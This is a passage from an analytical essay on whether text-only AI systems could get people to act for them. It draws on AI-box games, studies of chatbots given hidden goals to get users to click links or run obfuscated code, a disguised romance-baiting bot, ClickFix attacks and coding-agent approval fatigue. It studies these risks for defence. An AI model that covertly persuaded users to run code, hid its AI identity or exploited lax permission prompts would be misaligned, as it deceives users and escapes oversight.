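The last game in the table best shows what the rules leave out. The gatekeeper behaved like a bureaucracy, answering that the law forbade a test or that a colleague would have to approve it, and never let the AI out. But by the end the AI had access to the medical databases of 500 leading American hospitals and a constant stream of video from people's phones, and nanobots it had designed were loose in the atmosphere after the gatekeeper's imaginary engineers had checked them. The AI player correctly recorded a loss under Yudkowsky's rules.

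Readers disagreed about whether this amounted to an escape. Some thought a capable AI could easily hide a flaw in the design, perhaps one that slowly damaged an ecosystem, and then demand its freedom in return for the remedy. Another objected that engineers have good tools for analysing blueprints and programs, and would be suspicious of a design more complicated than its purpose required. Concessions in a story have no real consequences, so the game is poor evidence of how freely people would make them in reality. It does show that a gatekeeper can refuse to release the AI for over two hours while granting access and carrying out its plans.

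The same gap came up in *The AI Box Experiment*, a thread that a user called Byzantine Laser started on the forum of a science-fiction role-playing game. One participant, Arenamontanus, offered real prisons as a counterexample to the boxing games. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but few get out that way because they face a system with checks and penalties rather than a lone decision-maker. Byzantine Laser suggested that people who rarely or never talk to the AI should control its links to the outside world.

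Extra guards are a sensible defence against a gatekeeper who has been persuaded. But Arenamontanus also noted that somebody could "free" an AI by running its program or following its innocuous-seeming advice. Extra guards help with this only if one of them can recognise the program or advice as a problem.

The gatekeeper is also unusually well warned. They know that the other party wants to get out, which act would release it, and that everything it types may be a tactic. The games test whether one forewarned person will deliberately release an AI, so their results don't measure how often people do an AI's work because they rely on it.

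The companies that build AI systems are also not much like Yudkowsky's gatekeeper. Datawitch points out that OpenAI and Google gave their systems internet access within months of launching them. Another reader replied that people at these companies still read a model's output before approving its release, and probably overrate their own resistance to being fooled. Their job is closer to the gatekeeper's, though they work for an organisation that wants a product to sell.

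Yudkowsky suggested a variant that would cover some of what the experiments miss. The AI could also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a "Trojan Horse gift", and a third person would read the chat to decide whether this had happened. He left it for others to try. Even this variant would count only trickery, not a harmless program that the gatekeeper had asked for and ran at home.

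## Controlled experiments in which a chatbot asks people to act

Unlike a gatekeeper in the AI-box game, people who use a chatbot usually have no warning about which acts to refuse. The acts that would make up for a text-only model's missing tools, such as running a few lines of code, are also much smaller than releasing the model. Several research groups have tested how often people do such things when a language model asks.

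### A chatbot with a hidden agenda

*Gemma 2* (2024), a technical report by the Gemma Team at Google DeepMind on a family of small language models, describes the test closest to this subject. The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website where people are paid to take part in studies, and told them they would be talking to a chatbot designed to help them learn new things. They gave the chatbot a secret goal of persuading the participant to click a suspicious link, find the email address of the first author of a particular paper, or run obfuscated JavaScript (web page code rewritten so that a reader can't easily tell what it does) in their browser. The table gives the share of participants who did each thing.

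| Model | Clicked the link | Found the address | Ran the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 43% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 18% | 18% | 14% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36% | 12% | 17% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 34% | 9% | 11% |

The people who found the address did a web search for the chatbot, and those who ran the code executed a program for it. All were unwitting because they didn't know the purpose of the request, and those who ran the code probably didn't know its content either.

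The differences between models are hard to interpret. Gemini 1.0 Ultra scored lowest for the link and highest for the address. Two other persuasion tests in the report used samples of 100 people. If each figure here also comes from about 100 people, the 11% for running code has a margin of error of about six points either way. The differences between the scores of 11%, 14% and 17% could then easily be due to chance.

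The Gemma Team thought people probably complied because a study on Prolific is a trusted setting. This is a serious limitation, because participants had good reason to assume somebody had checked the study, and some may have thought clicking the link was part of the job. The test also had no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have run the code if the request had come from a plain instruction page.

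A companion test did have a control group. In it, a chatbot tried to persuade people to give part of a £20 bonus to charity. The average amounts people agreed to give ranged from £2.61 to £4.10, and no model did significantly better than a page that simply asked for a donation. People might likewise run a model's code simply because a study puts it in front of them. The model would still get its code run, but a defence against persuasive language would do little to protect those people.

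Skill at deception also seems to have mattered little. In another test, the models tried to convince people of wrong answers to simple factual questions, such as whether Italy or Mexico had tomatoes first. Human persuaders moved beliefs towards the wrong answer by 23 points on average, and none of the four models moved them by more than 9. Yet three of these models got at least a third of participants to click a suspicious link.

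### A week of messages from a disguised chatbot

In the hidden-agenda test, a stranger's chatbot made its request in a single conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested a request made after a week of friendly messages. The paper studies romance baiting, a fraud in which criminals befriend people online for weeks or months and then steer them to a fake investment platform.

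The researchers told 22 volunteers, mostly from a university community, that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day each over seven days. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was a program that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write its messages and GPT-4o to summarise each day's chat, so it could continue the conversation the next day. The program added typing errors and delays, broke long replies into short messages, and got in touch again after long silences. The researchers instructed it not to reveal that it was an AI.

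On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The AI partner succeeded with ten people (46%) and the human partner with four (18%).

Gressel and colleagues call this difference significant, but with 22 people it is weak evidence that the AI was more persuasive. Every participant dealt with both partners, so only those who installed exactly one app help to decide between them. Suppose that all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the AI partner's. Then six people installed only the AI partner's app and nobody installed only the other. If the partners were equally persuasive, the chance of a split this uneven in either direction would be

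$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{6}\approx 0.03.$$

If nobody installed both apps, the split would be ten to four, and the chance would be

$$2\sum_{i=10}^{14}\binom{14}{i}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{14}\approx 0.18.$$

The 46% has a 95% confidence interval of about 27% to 65%. Another ten people started the study but withdrew, which the researchers attribute to lack of time or interest. Counting all ten as refusals would lower the AI partner's rate to 31%.

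The comparison was also uneven because the AI partner recommended a productivity app and the human partner a puzzle app, each with its own pretext. The human partners did this as part of their regular work, while the program always gave attentive replies. Participants sent the program between 70% and 80% of all their messages and rated it higher than the human partners on the researchers' combined trust scale ($p = 0.007$).

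Ethical rules prevented the researchers from asking for money, and they treat the installation as a measure of trust, not a forecast of financial losses. People have much less reason to refuse a free app than to refuse to hand over their savings, so fewer would probably comply with a real scam. For a system that has no means of running software, though, the installation is useful in itself, because it puts another party's program on the person's phone.

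The participants did not know that an AI was involved. One suspected it and asked, but believed the reply that "he" was typing between work projects. When the researchers later revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight.

They also interviewed people who had worked in the compounds where criminal groups run these scams. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 on reported that workers there used ChatGPT every day. The workers, many of them victims of human trafficking, paste a target's messages into ChatGPT and copy the reply back into the chat. Interviewees said the main obstacle to full automation was cost, because forced labour is still cheaper than connecting a program to the model. The workers relay the chatbot's words knowingly and under threat of violence, while the target does not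 know that software wrote them.

### Petitions, investments and supplements

In the largest experiment, Akbulut and colleagues compared the chatbot with flip cards rather than with a person. They ran nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, covering public policy, investing and health supplements. About a third of the participants read flip cards that mostly favoured one option. The others exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one option. In half of these conversations, the researchers also instructed it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the other half, they instructed it not to deceive people or invent facts.

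Participants then had two chances to act. In the policy studies they could agree to sign a petition and give part of their bonus to a campaign group. In the investment studies they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a bonus on the investment they had chosen. In the health studies they could ask to see a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of a supplement. The researchers had invented the groups, funds and supplements, but participants learned this only afterwards.

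Akbulut and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. If a share $p$ of people do something, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. For example, 481 of the 1,193 people who talked to the manipulative version about policy agreed to sign, compared with 409 of the 1,218 who read cards. This gives

$$\frac{481/712}{409/809}\approx 1.34.$$

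In the table, a belief counts as stronger if the participant moved at least half of the remaining distance towards the extreme of a 100-point scale, and as reversed if they crossed the midpoint. Either change had to be in the direction the cards or the chatbot favoured. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference from the cards, and an asterisk marks ratios whose 95% confidence interval excludes 1.

| Topic and outcome | Cards | Chatbot, no instruction to manipulate | Chatbot, instructed to manipulate | Odds ratios against cards |
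|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief stronger | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.39\*, 1.46\* |
| Policy: belief reversed | 31% | 46% | 49% | 1.83\*, 2.10\* |
| Policy: petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.25\*, 1.34\* |
| Policy: donation | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25, 1.25 |
| Investing: belief stronger | 17% | 42% | 49% | 3.53\*, 4.76\* |
| Investing: belief reversed | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.05\*, 3.44\* |
| Investing: adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.16, 1.20 |
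| Investing: bonus staked | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.38\*, 1.52\* |
| Health: belief stronger | 58% | 50% | 59% | 0.73\*, 1.04 |
| Health: belief reversed | 46% | 41% | 55% | 0.79, 1.42\* |
| Health: adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.05, 1.07 |
| Health: supplement trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.02, 1.16 |

The chatbot changed people's views more than their actions. On investing, it raised the share of people who reversed their view by about 30 percentage points, but it raised the share who staked their bonus by only about 10. On health, it had no clear effect on either action.

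In these experiments, the chatbot only argued for a policy or a product. The study itself then offered participants a way to act on the view they had reached. The petition always matched the participant's final opinion, and the bonus went into the allocation they had chosen. The results are therefore better evidence of how far people act on views that a chatbot has influenced than of how many would run a command because a chatbot told them to.

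The results also depend heavily on what the chatbot is compared with. The health cards were unusually effective, perhaps because the researchers presented them as reviews by people who had tried the supplements. Participants also found the chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health than on the other topics. Akbulut and colleagues suggest this may be a side effect of its safety training.

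Results differed between countries on every outcome. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and the US differed from each other in 5 of 12. On policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to act even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But the comparisons combine people who talked to the chatbot with people who read the cards, so there is no estimate of the chatbot's effect in each country. Indian participants may have been more willing to sign and donate regardless of what they had seen.

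### Why more manipulation did not mean more influence

Akbulut and colleagues had another language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of the chatbot's replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was not. Yet none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two versions, although the version instructed to manipulate should have been far more effective if the cues had caused most of the persuasion. Across all three topics, three of the twelve outcomes differed significantly, and all three were beliefs.

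One reason may be that some cues backfire. People were less likely to end up agreeing with the chatbot when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on their sources of information. If some cues help and others backfire, the average could stay much the same. But these are only correlations. The chatbot may have used guilt mostly with people who were already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

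Ordinary argument may also account for most of the model's influence in both versions. Both had the same goal and the same time to pursue it, and an earlier experiment that Akbulut and colleagues cite found that the amount of factual information in a model's replies was a main source of its persuasiveness. Errors in counting the cues are a less likely explanation. The judging model labelled 95% of clear examples correctly but agreed with human labels on only 57% of difficult ones, which makes the exact rates doubtful but would hardly produce a threefold difference. Training these cues out of a model might therefore leave most of its influence intact.

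### Disclosing what the chatbot is for

A different defence is to tell people they are talking to an AI system. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know this. In the week before the requirement took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether telling people protects them from persuasion (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*).

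In one experiment, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot built on gpt-5.6-terra, which argued for one of 60 policies. One group saw no notice. Another saw a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat. A third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal that it was trying to persuade. The chatbot was the same for all three groups.

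Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice and by 13.1 points with the label, but by only 6.3 points when the instructions were shown.

The label failed because it told people something they already knew. In every group, 98% or 99% of participants said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot. They didn't know its purpose, and telling them halved the effect. A label might have more effect on people like Gressel's volunteers, who believed they were writing to a person, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

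Even so, people who had just read the chatbot's orders moved about six points towards its position. Knowing that the other side is trying to persuade you helps but doesn't make you immune, which fits the experience of several gatekeepers in the AI-box games. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked for people's opinions of the policy, the chatbot and the campaign, but did not test whether people would do anything for the chatbot, so it is unclear whether the same notice would halve the number who click a link. They had also chosen policies on which chatbots had been persuasive before, and they note that the effect of a notice may fade as people get used to it.

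Such a notice also depends on somebody knowing the purpose and reporting it honestly. The researchers could quote the chatbot's instructions because they had written them. If a model pursued a goal that no one had given it, its operator would have nothing to put in the notice. When people rely on a chatbot for ordinary help, there may be no persuasive purpose to disclose.

### Advice without a hidden goal

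Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of ordinary help in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems), recruited a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing a question about their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. All participants knew they were talking to a language model, and the researchers had told them to treat its advice with caution.

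Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal question reported following the chatbot's advice. In the control group, which received suggestions about hobbies, 59.5% reported doing so. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, while instructing it to give more actionable advice had no clear effect.

People did not become noticeably more careful as the stakes rose. The researchers had language models rate how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming each piece of advice was, and people reported following more than 60% of the advice rated high or very high. Experienced chatbot users were somewhat more likely than beginners to follow advice, so familiarity does not seem to make people more cautious.

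Most of this is reliance, by the test of whether the user already wanted to take that kind of step. The participants had chosen the subject and wanted help with it, and the model had no aim beyond giving advice. The rate is several times higher than any rate for running code in the hidden-agenda test. The two rates are not directly comparable, but the difference is what one would expect if people act much more readily on answers to their own questions than on unsolicited requests.

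The 75.6% may still overstate the chatbot's influence. The figure is self-reported, and some people may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Some would also have taken the same step, such as exercising more or talking to their partner, without any advice. The control group can't correct for this because it also received advice. People were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, which suggests the chatbot did not merely confirm existing plans, but this too is a correlation.

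A high rate also doesn't prove that people were careless. A separate model screened every reply, and a later review found that only 0.09% of the chatbot's messages were potentially harmful. The filter blocked these messages before anyone saw them, so participants had little reason to distrust what they read. But the advice did them no lasting good, since after two to three weeks their well-being was no better than that of the people who had talked about hobbies.

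There is also some evidence that people notice bad reasons. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice from an AI system when its justification was poor. This result is more reassuring for moral questions, where anyone can judge the reasons, than for terminal commands, where a user who can't read the code has only the chatbot's explanation to go on.

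### From paid participants to ordinary users

All these people were study participants, and most had to keep talking for a minimum time or number of messages. An ordinary user who receives a strange request can close the window, and has no research team to vouch for the link. People are therefore probably less likely to comply with unexpected requests outside a study, though the experiments can't show how much less likely.

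It would have to be very much lower before a popular chatbot's requests stopped working altogether. In the hidden-agenda test, Gemma 2 got 11% of people to run obfuscated code. Suppose that the setting inflated this rate a thousandfold, so that the true rate is $p = 0.00011$. If the model asked 50,000 people, each deciding independently, the chance that at least one would run the code is

$$1-(1-0.00011)^{50{,}000}\approx 99.6\%.$$

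If the setting had inflated the rate ten thousandfold, the chance would still be about 42%. These figures don't account for somebody reporting the request and the operator stopping the model. The experiments measured how many people complied but not how many would have reported the request, so the reporting rate $q$ is unknown. Disclosure might raise it, since participants who had read the chatbot's instructions also favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it.

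Experiments may, however, understate people's reliance on a chatbot, because participants have little use for the result, while someone whose website is down badly wants the next command to work. Field studies of people who paste in commands from strangers are a better guide to ordinary behaviour than laboratory experiments.

Researchers also arranged the attempts at influence in these experiments. They wrote the secret goals for Gemma 2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and they based the romance-baiting program's agenda on scammers' playbooks. The studies therefore measure how well such attempts work. Finding out how often models make them requires tests in which nobody has told the model to influence anyone. The manipulation study provides limited evidence for one model. In simulated conversations where Gemini 3 Pro had only to help a person reach a decision, 1.9% of its replies contained a manipulative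 cue, but errors by the model judging the replies could account for a share that small.

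## Field studies of people letting strangers and machines past a barrier

An attacker who can't pick a lock may turn to social engineering and ask someone with a key to hold the door. Many social engineers work only by phone or email, and rely on the people they reach to let them in, give them a password or click a link. A text-only model is in much the same position. Field studies of such attacks also avoid one weakness of the chatbot experiments, because the people in them are going about their own business and no research team appears to vouch for the request.

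### A robot at the door

In *Piggybacking Robots*, Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) tested whether people would let a robot into a locked building. They placed a small wheeled robot outside two card-access student dormitories at Harvard. A hidden operator drove it and chose what it said from a few fixed sentences. It greeted people and asked them to let it in, said "Please" if they walked on, and could answer questions with "Yes" or "No". In some trials the robot carried a box of cookies and the logo of an invented delivery company, and said it was making a delivery. In others it stood inside and asked to be let out.

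| Request | People on their own who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain robot asks to come in | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Robot with cookies asks to come in | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Plain robot asks to go out | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |

The samples are small, but the 95% confidence intervals for people on their own don't overlap. They are roughly 7% to 43% for the plain robot and 55% to 89% for the one with cookies. The two robots used almost the same script, so a visible purpose seems to have mattered more than what the robot said. Many people who met the plain robot said they couldn't tell what it was for, while nearly everyone who met the other one thought it was delivering cookies. Booth and colleagues cite a similar result from a simulated emergency. All 26 participants followed a guide robot, several of them because of its illuminated sign.

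Residents had good reason to refuse. Signs at every entrance told them not to let strangers in, and less than a week earlier the students had received an email about thieves who got in by following residents. When a member of one group asked the robot whether it had a card, the robot repeated its request, and the group let it in.

In 15 of the 72 trials, somebody mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those 15 they helped it anyway. Booth and colleagues suggest that people assumed someone else would deal with the danger. The interviews may explain part of the result, because the researchers asked those who had helped what concerns they had, but asked those who had refused why they refused. A helper who thought of bombs only afterwards would therefore count as having ignored the risk.

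Novelty probably also helped the robot. One student said she let it in only so she could share the video. People readily hold doors for other people too. In 1999, undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts.

### Flash drives on a campus

Some organisations protect a computer with an air gap, meaning they connect it to no network. Data can then reach it only if somebody carries it there, for example on a USB flash drive. In *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find* (2016), Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues dropped 297 USB flash drives around the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. Some had keys attached or a return address, some were labelled "confidential" or "final exam solutions", and some had no label. The files on them were web pages containing an image stored on the researchers' server. When someone opened a file on a computer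 connected to the internet, the computer requested the image and the server logged the request.

People opened files on 135 of the drives (45%), the first within six minutes of the drop. By the end of the week, people had removed 290 drives (98%) from where they were dropped. The share that people plugged in lies between 45% and 98%, because the server recorded a drive only if the finder opened a file while online.

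That also means the study could not observe anyone carrying a drive across an air gap. It shows that many people will connect an unknown object to an ordinary computer, but the staff of a laboratory with an isolated machine may well be more careful. Criminals still use the method. According to TechTarget's *ClickFix and removable media lead malware delivery methods*, the security company ReliaQuest ranked removable media second among the ways malware reached its customers between March and May 2026.

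The finders acted without being asked. Of those who answered a survey, 68% said they wanted to find the owner and 18% said they were curious. People opened files on 29% of the drives with a return address and 45% of the unlabelled ones, which fits the stated wish to find the owner, though the difference could be due to chance ($p = 0.10$). Wanting to return a drive did not make people careful about what they opened. When a drive held both a résumé, which would probably identify its owner, and holiday photographs, nearly half looked at a photograph first.

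The finders were no less security-conscious than their peers on a standard questionnaire, so Tischer and colleagues describe them as typical members of the university. Yet 68% of those surveyed had taken no precautions. Their wish to help a stranger was enough to get them to open an unknown file, so the study is closer to a case of reliance than of persuasion.

### Emails written by language models

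Phishing uses deceptive messages to make people click a link, open a file or give away credentials such as passwords. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), the largest trial of personalised phishing by language models, targeted 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular security training. A program searched the web for each email address, and language models condensed the results into a profile and wrote a message to suit it, such as an invitation to a conference. This cost about three cents per email.

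Of the 3,177 personalised emails that arrived, 330 led to a click (10.4%). Two generic emails, one written by a person and one by a model, had click rates of about 4%. A researcher who spent seven minutes on each of 100 people got 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails (24%). The trial stopped at the click, so it doesn't show how many people would have entered a password.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by a model almost triples the click rate. That is probably too high, because the groups differed in another way. Only people with some public information online could receive a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, which allows a fairer comparison:

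| Public information about the recipient | Personalised, by a model | Generic, by a model | Generic, by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% | 7.6% | 3.3% |
| Medium | 12.1% | 7.2% | 6.1% |
| Much | 6.3% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| None found | — | 3.2% | 4.0% |

Among people with public information, the six generic rates average about 6%, so personalisation seems to have less than doubled the rate. Each of those six groups had only about 100 people, so these figures are quite uncertain. Personalisation appears to have had the smallest effect on the people about whom the models had the most information.

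A smaller trial had far higher rates. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 101 participants in four groups. Ordinary scam emails got 12% of recipients to click, while emails by human experts and fully automated emails each got 54%. If the groups were equal in size, each 54% figure has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the trial is too small to show that the model matched the experts. But even the low end of that range is about three times the rate at the German university.

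Czybik and colleagues used open models that an attacker could run privately, and their recipients had been told a week earlier to expect phishing, both of which would lower the click rate. But they had also arranged for the university's spam filter to let everything through, which real attackers can't do. Click rates therefore depend on the particular people, messages and filters involved, and neither trial gives a general figure for how often people comply with requests in a machine's messages.

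### ClickFix

A ClickFix attack requires the victim to do more than click. A web page shows visitors a fake error or a fake test to prove they are human, and tells them to resolve it by pasting a command into their own computer. The command installs malicious software. Microsoft's *MDDR 2025 Government Executive Summary* (2025) describes this as tricking users into executing malicious code themselves, which bypasses traditional protections against phishing. The attacker cannot run anything on the machine, so the visitor runs the command, as the cycling club's volunteer did for a chatbot.

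The technique first appeared in 2024 and quickly became one of the main ways to break into other people's computers. It accounted for 47% of the initial-access cases that Microsoft's Defender Experts team handled in 2025, according to The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026). Help Net Security's *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress attributed to it 53.2% of 2025 activity by loaders, the small programs that bring in other malware. ReliaQuest ranked it first among delivery methods for March to May 2026.

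Microsoft's 2026 figures use broader categories. Execution by users, valid accounts, social engineering and phishing together made up 73.3% of initial access attempts, according to InfoCom's *Η AI επιταχύνει τις κυβερνοεπιθέσεις και αυξάνει την πίεση στις επιχειρήσεις* (2026), a Greek news report. That total includes logins with stolen passwords, which may not have involved tricking anyone at the time.

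All these figures are shares of detected attacks. They show that enough people comply to make ClickFix worthwhile for criminals, but not what proportion of visitors comply, because nobody has published how many people saw the pages and left.

### Instructions inside a chatbot's website

Criminals have also put such instructions on the chatbots' own websites. ChatGPT and Claude both let users publish a conversation at a web address that anyone can open. According to The Decoder's *Attackers abuse shared ChatGPT and Claude chats to spread malware*, these pages are on trusted domains, so security tools don't flag them and readers are more inclined to believe them.

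In a seven-week campaign, criminals bought Google advertisements for popular AI tools. The advertisements led to a genuine Claude page containing false support instructions, which told people to run a command that installed software to steal their passwords and cryptocurrency. LineaEDP's *Anthropic Claude.ai trasformato in una trappola malware*, an Italian news report, says that the security company TrendAI counted six waves of attacks and that Anthropic removed the material after TrendAI reported it. The criminals targeted technical users, who ought to be the hardest to fool. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse Shared Content for ChatGPT Phishing Campaign* describes a similar page that posed as an installation guide from "Apple Support".

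In these cases, people followed text that criminals had arranged for them to find, but another campaign used a live chatbot. ChatGPT users can set up a customised version with its own name and instructions, and criminals made one called "Plus 5.6". It answered every message by saying that the service was short of capacity and directing the visitor to a "backup" site, which hosted a ClickFix page. TechRadar's *Hackers host fake ChatGPT model on its official website* reports that Huntress responded to at least 40 incidents. This campaign is the closest field example to the hidden-agenda test with Gemma 2, although the chatbot only sent people to the page that made the dangerous request.

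The number of people who saw the message is again missing. Forty incidents would be 10% of 400 visitors but 0.01% of 400,000. Tom's Guide's *Security researchers discover fake ChatGPT ads that trick you into downloading malware* gives some idea of the effort behind such campaigns. It describes one that ran about 850 paid advertisements between May and August 2026, with an unknown number of victims.

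Abuse of AI platforms is still a small part of the problem. Huntress called the whole category "overhyped, for now", even though it knew of a malicious page on Claude's website that had hit 29 organisations in two days. But ESET (2026), another security company, lists AI-themed help pages among the places ClickFix spread to in the first half of the year. Some of these pages offer AI-generated solutions to faults that don't exist.

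### How a text-only model's position differs

Attackers have to give people a reason to comply, but a chatbot's user usually has one already. People were about four times as likely to admit a robot when it carried cookies, because the cookies explained why it was there. ClickFix pages have to show a fake problem before they can offer a fix. Someone who asks a chatbot to repair a website has a real problem, so a command in the reply already makes sense to them.

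The user also trusts the chatbot, often because it has helped before. Criminals paid for hundreds of advertisements to exploit some of that trust. A chatbot can make more than one attempt, answering the user's doubts and suggesting something else when a command doesn't work, whereas an email that arouses suspicion has usually failed. This should make people more willing to act on a chatbot's reply than on a stranger's message.

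Other differences make a text-only model weaker than the attackers. It can't choose whom to approach or write to anyone first, so it can't seek out the one person who holds a particular key. A ClickFix command can be short because it fetches the harmful program from somewhere else, but a text-only model has no server, so it would have to write the whole program into its reply or use something already online. A longer program gives a careful user or the chatbot provider's filter more to notice. The provider can also inspect the conversation afterwards, while some of the fake pages avoid detection by showing automated scanners something harmless.

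A chatbot would lose most of its advantages if it asked for something unrelated to the user's problem. Someone who asks for a recipe and is told to run a program is like the students who met the plain robot and couldn't tell its purpose. The field studies therefore suggest that users will often comply with steps that fit their purpose, and much less often with steps that don't. The studies give little reason to think users would notice an unwanted step hidden inside one that fits, since a user who can't read the command can judge it only by the purpose they already had.

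### Whether training helps

The university trial offers some evidence that training works against familiar tricks. In two campaigns there in 2024, 5.3% of academic staff and 7.0% of other staff clicked on fake password messages. In the new trial, 4.1% clicked on a message closely modelled on these. Czybik and colleagues think employees may have become more aware, but they also mention holidays and inactive accounts as possible reasons. Most of the new messages went to people with no public information online, who clicked somewhat less often than people with some did on average. There was no untrained group for comparison, so it is unclear whether training caused the fall.

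One in ten people clicked on a personalised email, even though everyone had received a briefing and links to training material the week before. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the researchers work, reports that they advise organisations to include personalised attacks in training and to plan for some accounts being compromised. The second recommendation seems safer to rely on. Harvard's signs and email did not stop people from letting the robot in either, though more might have done so without them.

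To defend against ClickFix, ReliaQuest recommends showing employees realistic imitations of the attack and teaching them never to paste commands into a window that runs them. Anyone who kept to this rule would be safe from the attack. But the rule would also have stopped the cycling club's volunteer from repairing the website, and chatbots give people commands to paste every day. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security company Push Security argues that AI tools have made pasting commands normal for people who lack the experience to tell a legitimate command from a malicious one. The rule is easy to teach, but employees who use a chatbot for technical help will soon have a good reason to break it.

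## Usage records of people running code and approving actions

Many people who use AI for technical work no longer have to paste commands. A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, combines a language model with a program on the user's computer that can edit files and run commands. The user describes a task and often only has to approve or reject the steps the agent proposes. The companies that make these agents can count these decisions, so there are better records of them than of what people do with commands they copy by hand.

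### How a coding agent asks

The model in a coding agent produces only text. It writes a proposed command in a fixed format. The surrounding program, called a harness, reads the text and either runs the command, refuses it, or shows it to the user in a permission prompt and waits. If the user approves, the harness runs the command and adds the output to the context.

In Stix and colleagues' terms, the agent has the affordance but lacks permission, which the user grants one action at a time. Approving an action takes much less effort than copying each command into a terminal, as the cycling club's volunteer did.

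Harnesses don't require approval for every action. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform where agents may freely edit files in the user's project but must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. One reason for this rule is that an agent could otherwise edit its own settings, including those that determine when it has to ask.

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out that the model writes the description of the action in the approval prompt, so a dangerous command can come with a reassuring reason, and that hidden characters can disguise the command itself. The paper therefore recommends that the harness show its own warning above the model's description.

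### Approval rates and standing rules

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users may have become less careful, but newer models may also have proposed fewer bad commands. The mix of users may have changed too, since people who disliked the prompts could by then leave approvals to software. Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts or what period either figure covers.

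Both figures also exclude all actions that ran without an approval prompt. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) without asking. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can do almost anything its user can. In addition, 25% of interactive sessions started with all permission checks bypassed. A single rule or bypass can allow hundreds of later actions that nobody reads.

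*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval, mostly to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt had shown a command but not what it would do to the files.

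In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests all looked alike. Security researchers call this approval fatigue. It is probably more common than reported, since people tend to overstate how careful they are.

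### What a high approval rate means

An approval rate of 97% does not by itself show that people are careless. Suppose that a share $d$ of prompts is dangerous, and that users approve a share $a_s$ of the safe ones and $a_d$ of the dangerous ones. The overall approval rate is then

$$(1-d)\,a_s+d\,a_d.$$

If, hypothetically, one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a user who rejected only the dangerous ones would approve 99.9% of prompts, while a user who approved everything without reading it would approve 100%. The overall approval rate would barely differ between these two users, and both would approve more than the average Claude Code user does. Users who reject 3% of prompts would be rejecting thirty for every dangerous one, so they must reject most of them for some other reason, such as preferring a different method.

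Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people approve by reflex. That may well be true, but the approval rate for dangerous commands, $a_d$, is better evidence of it.

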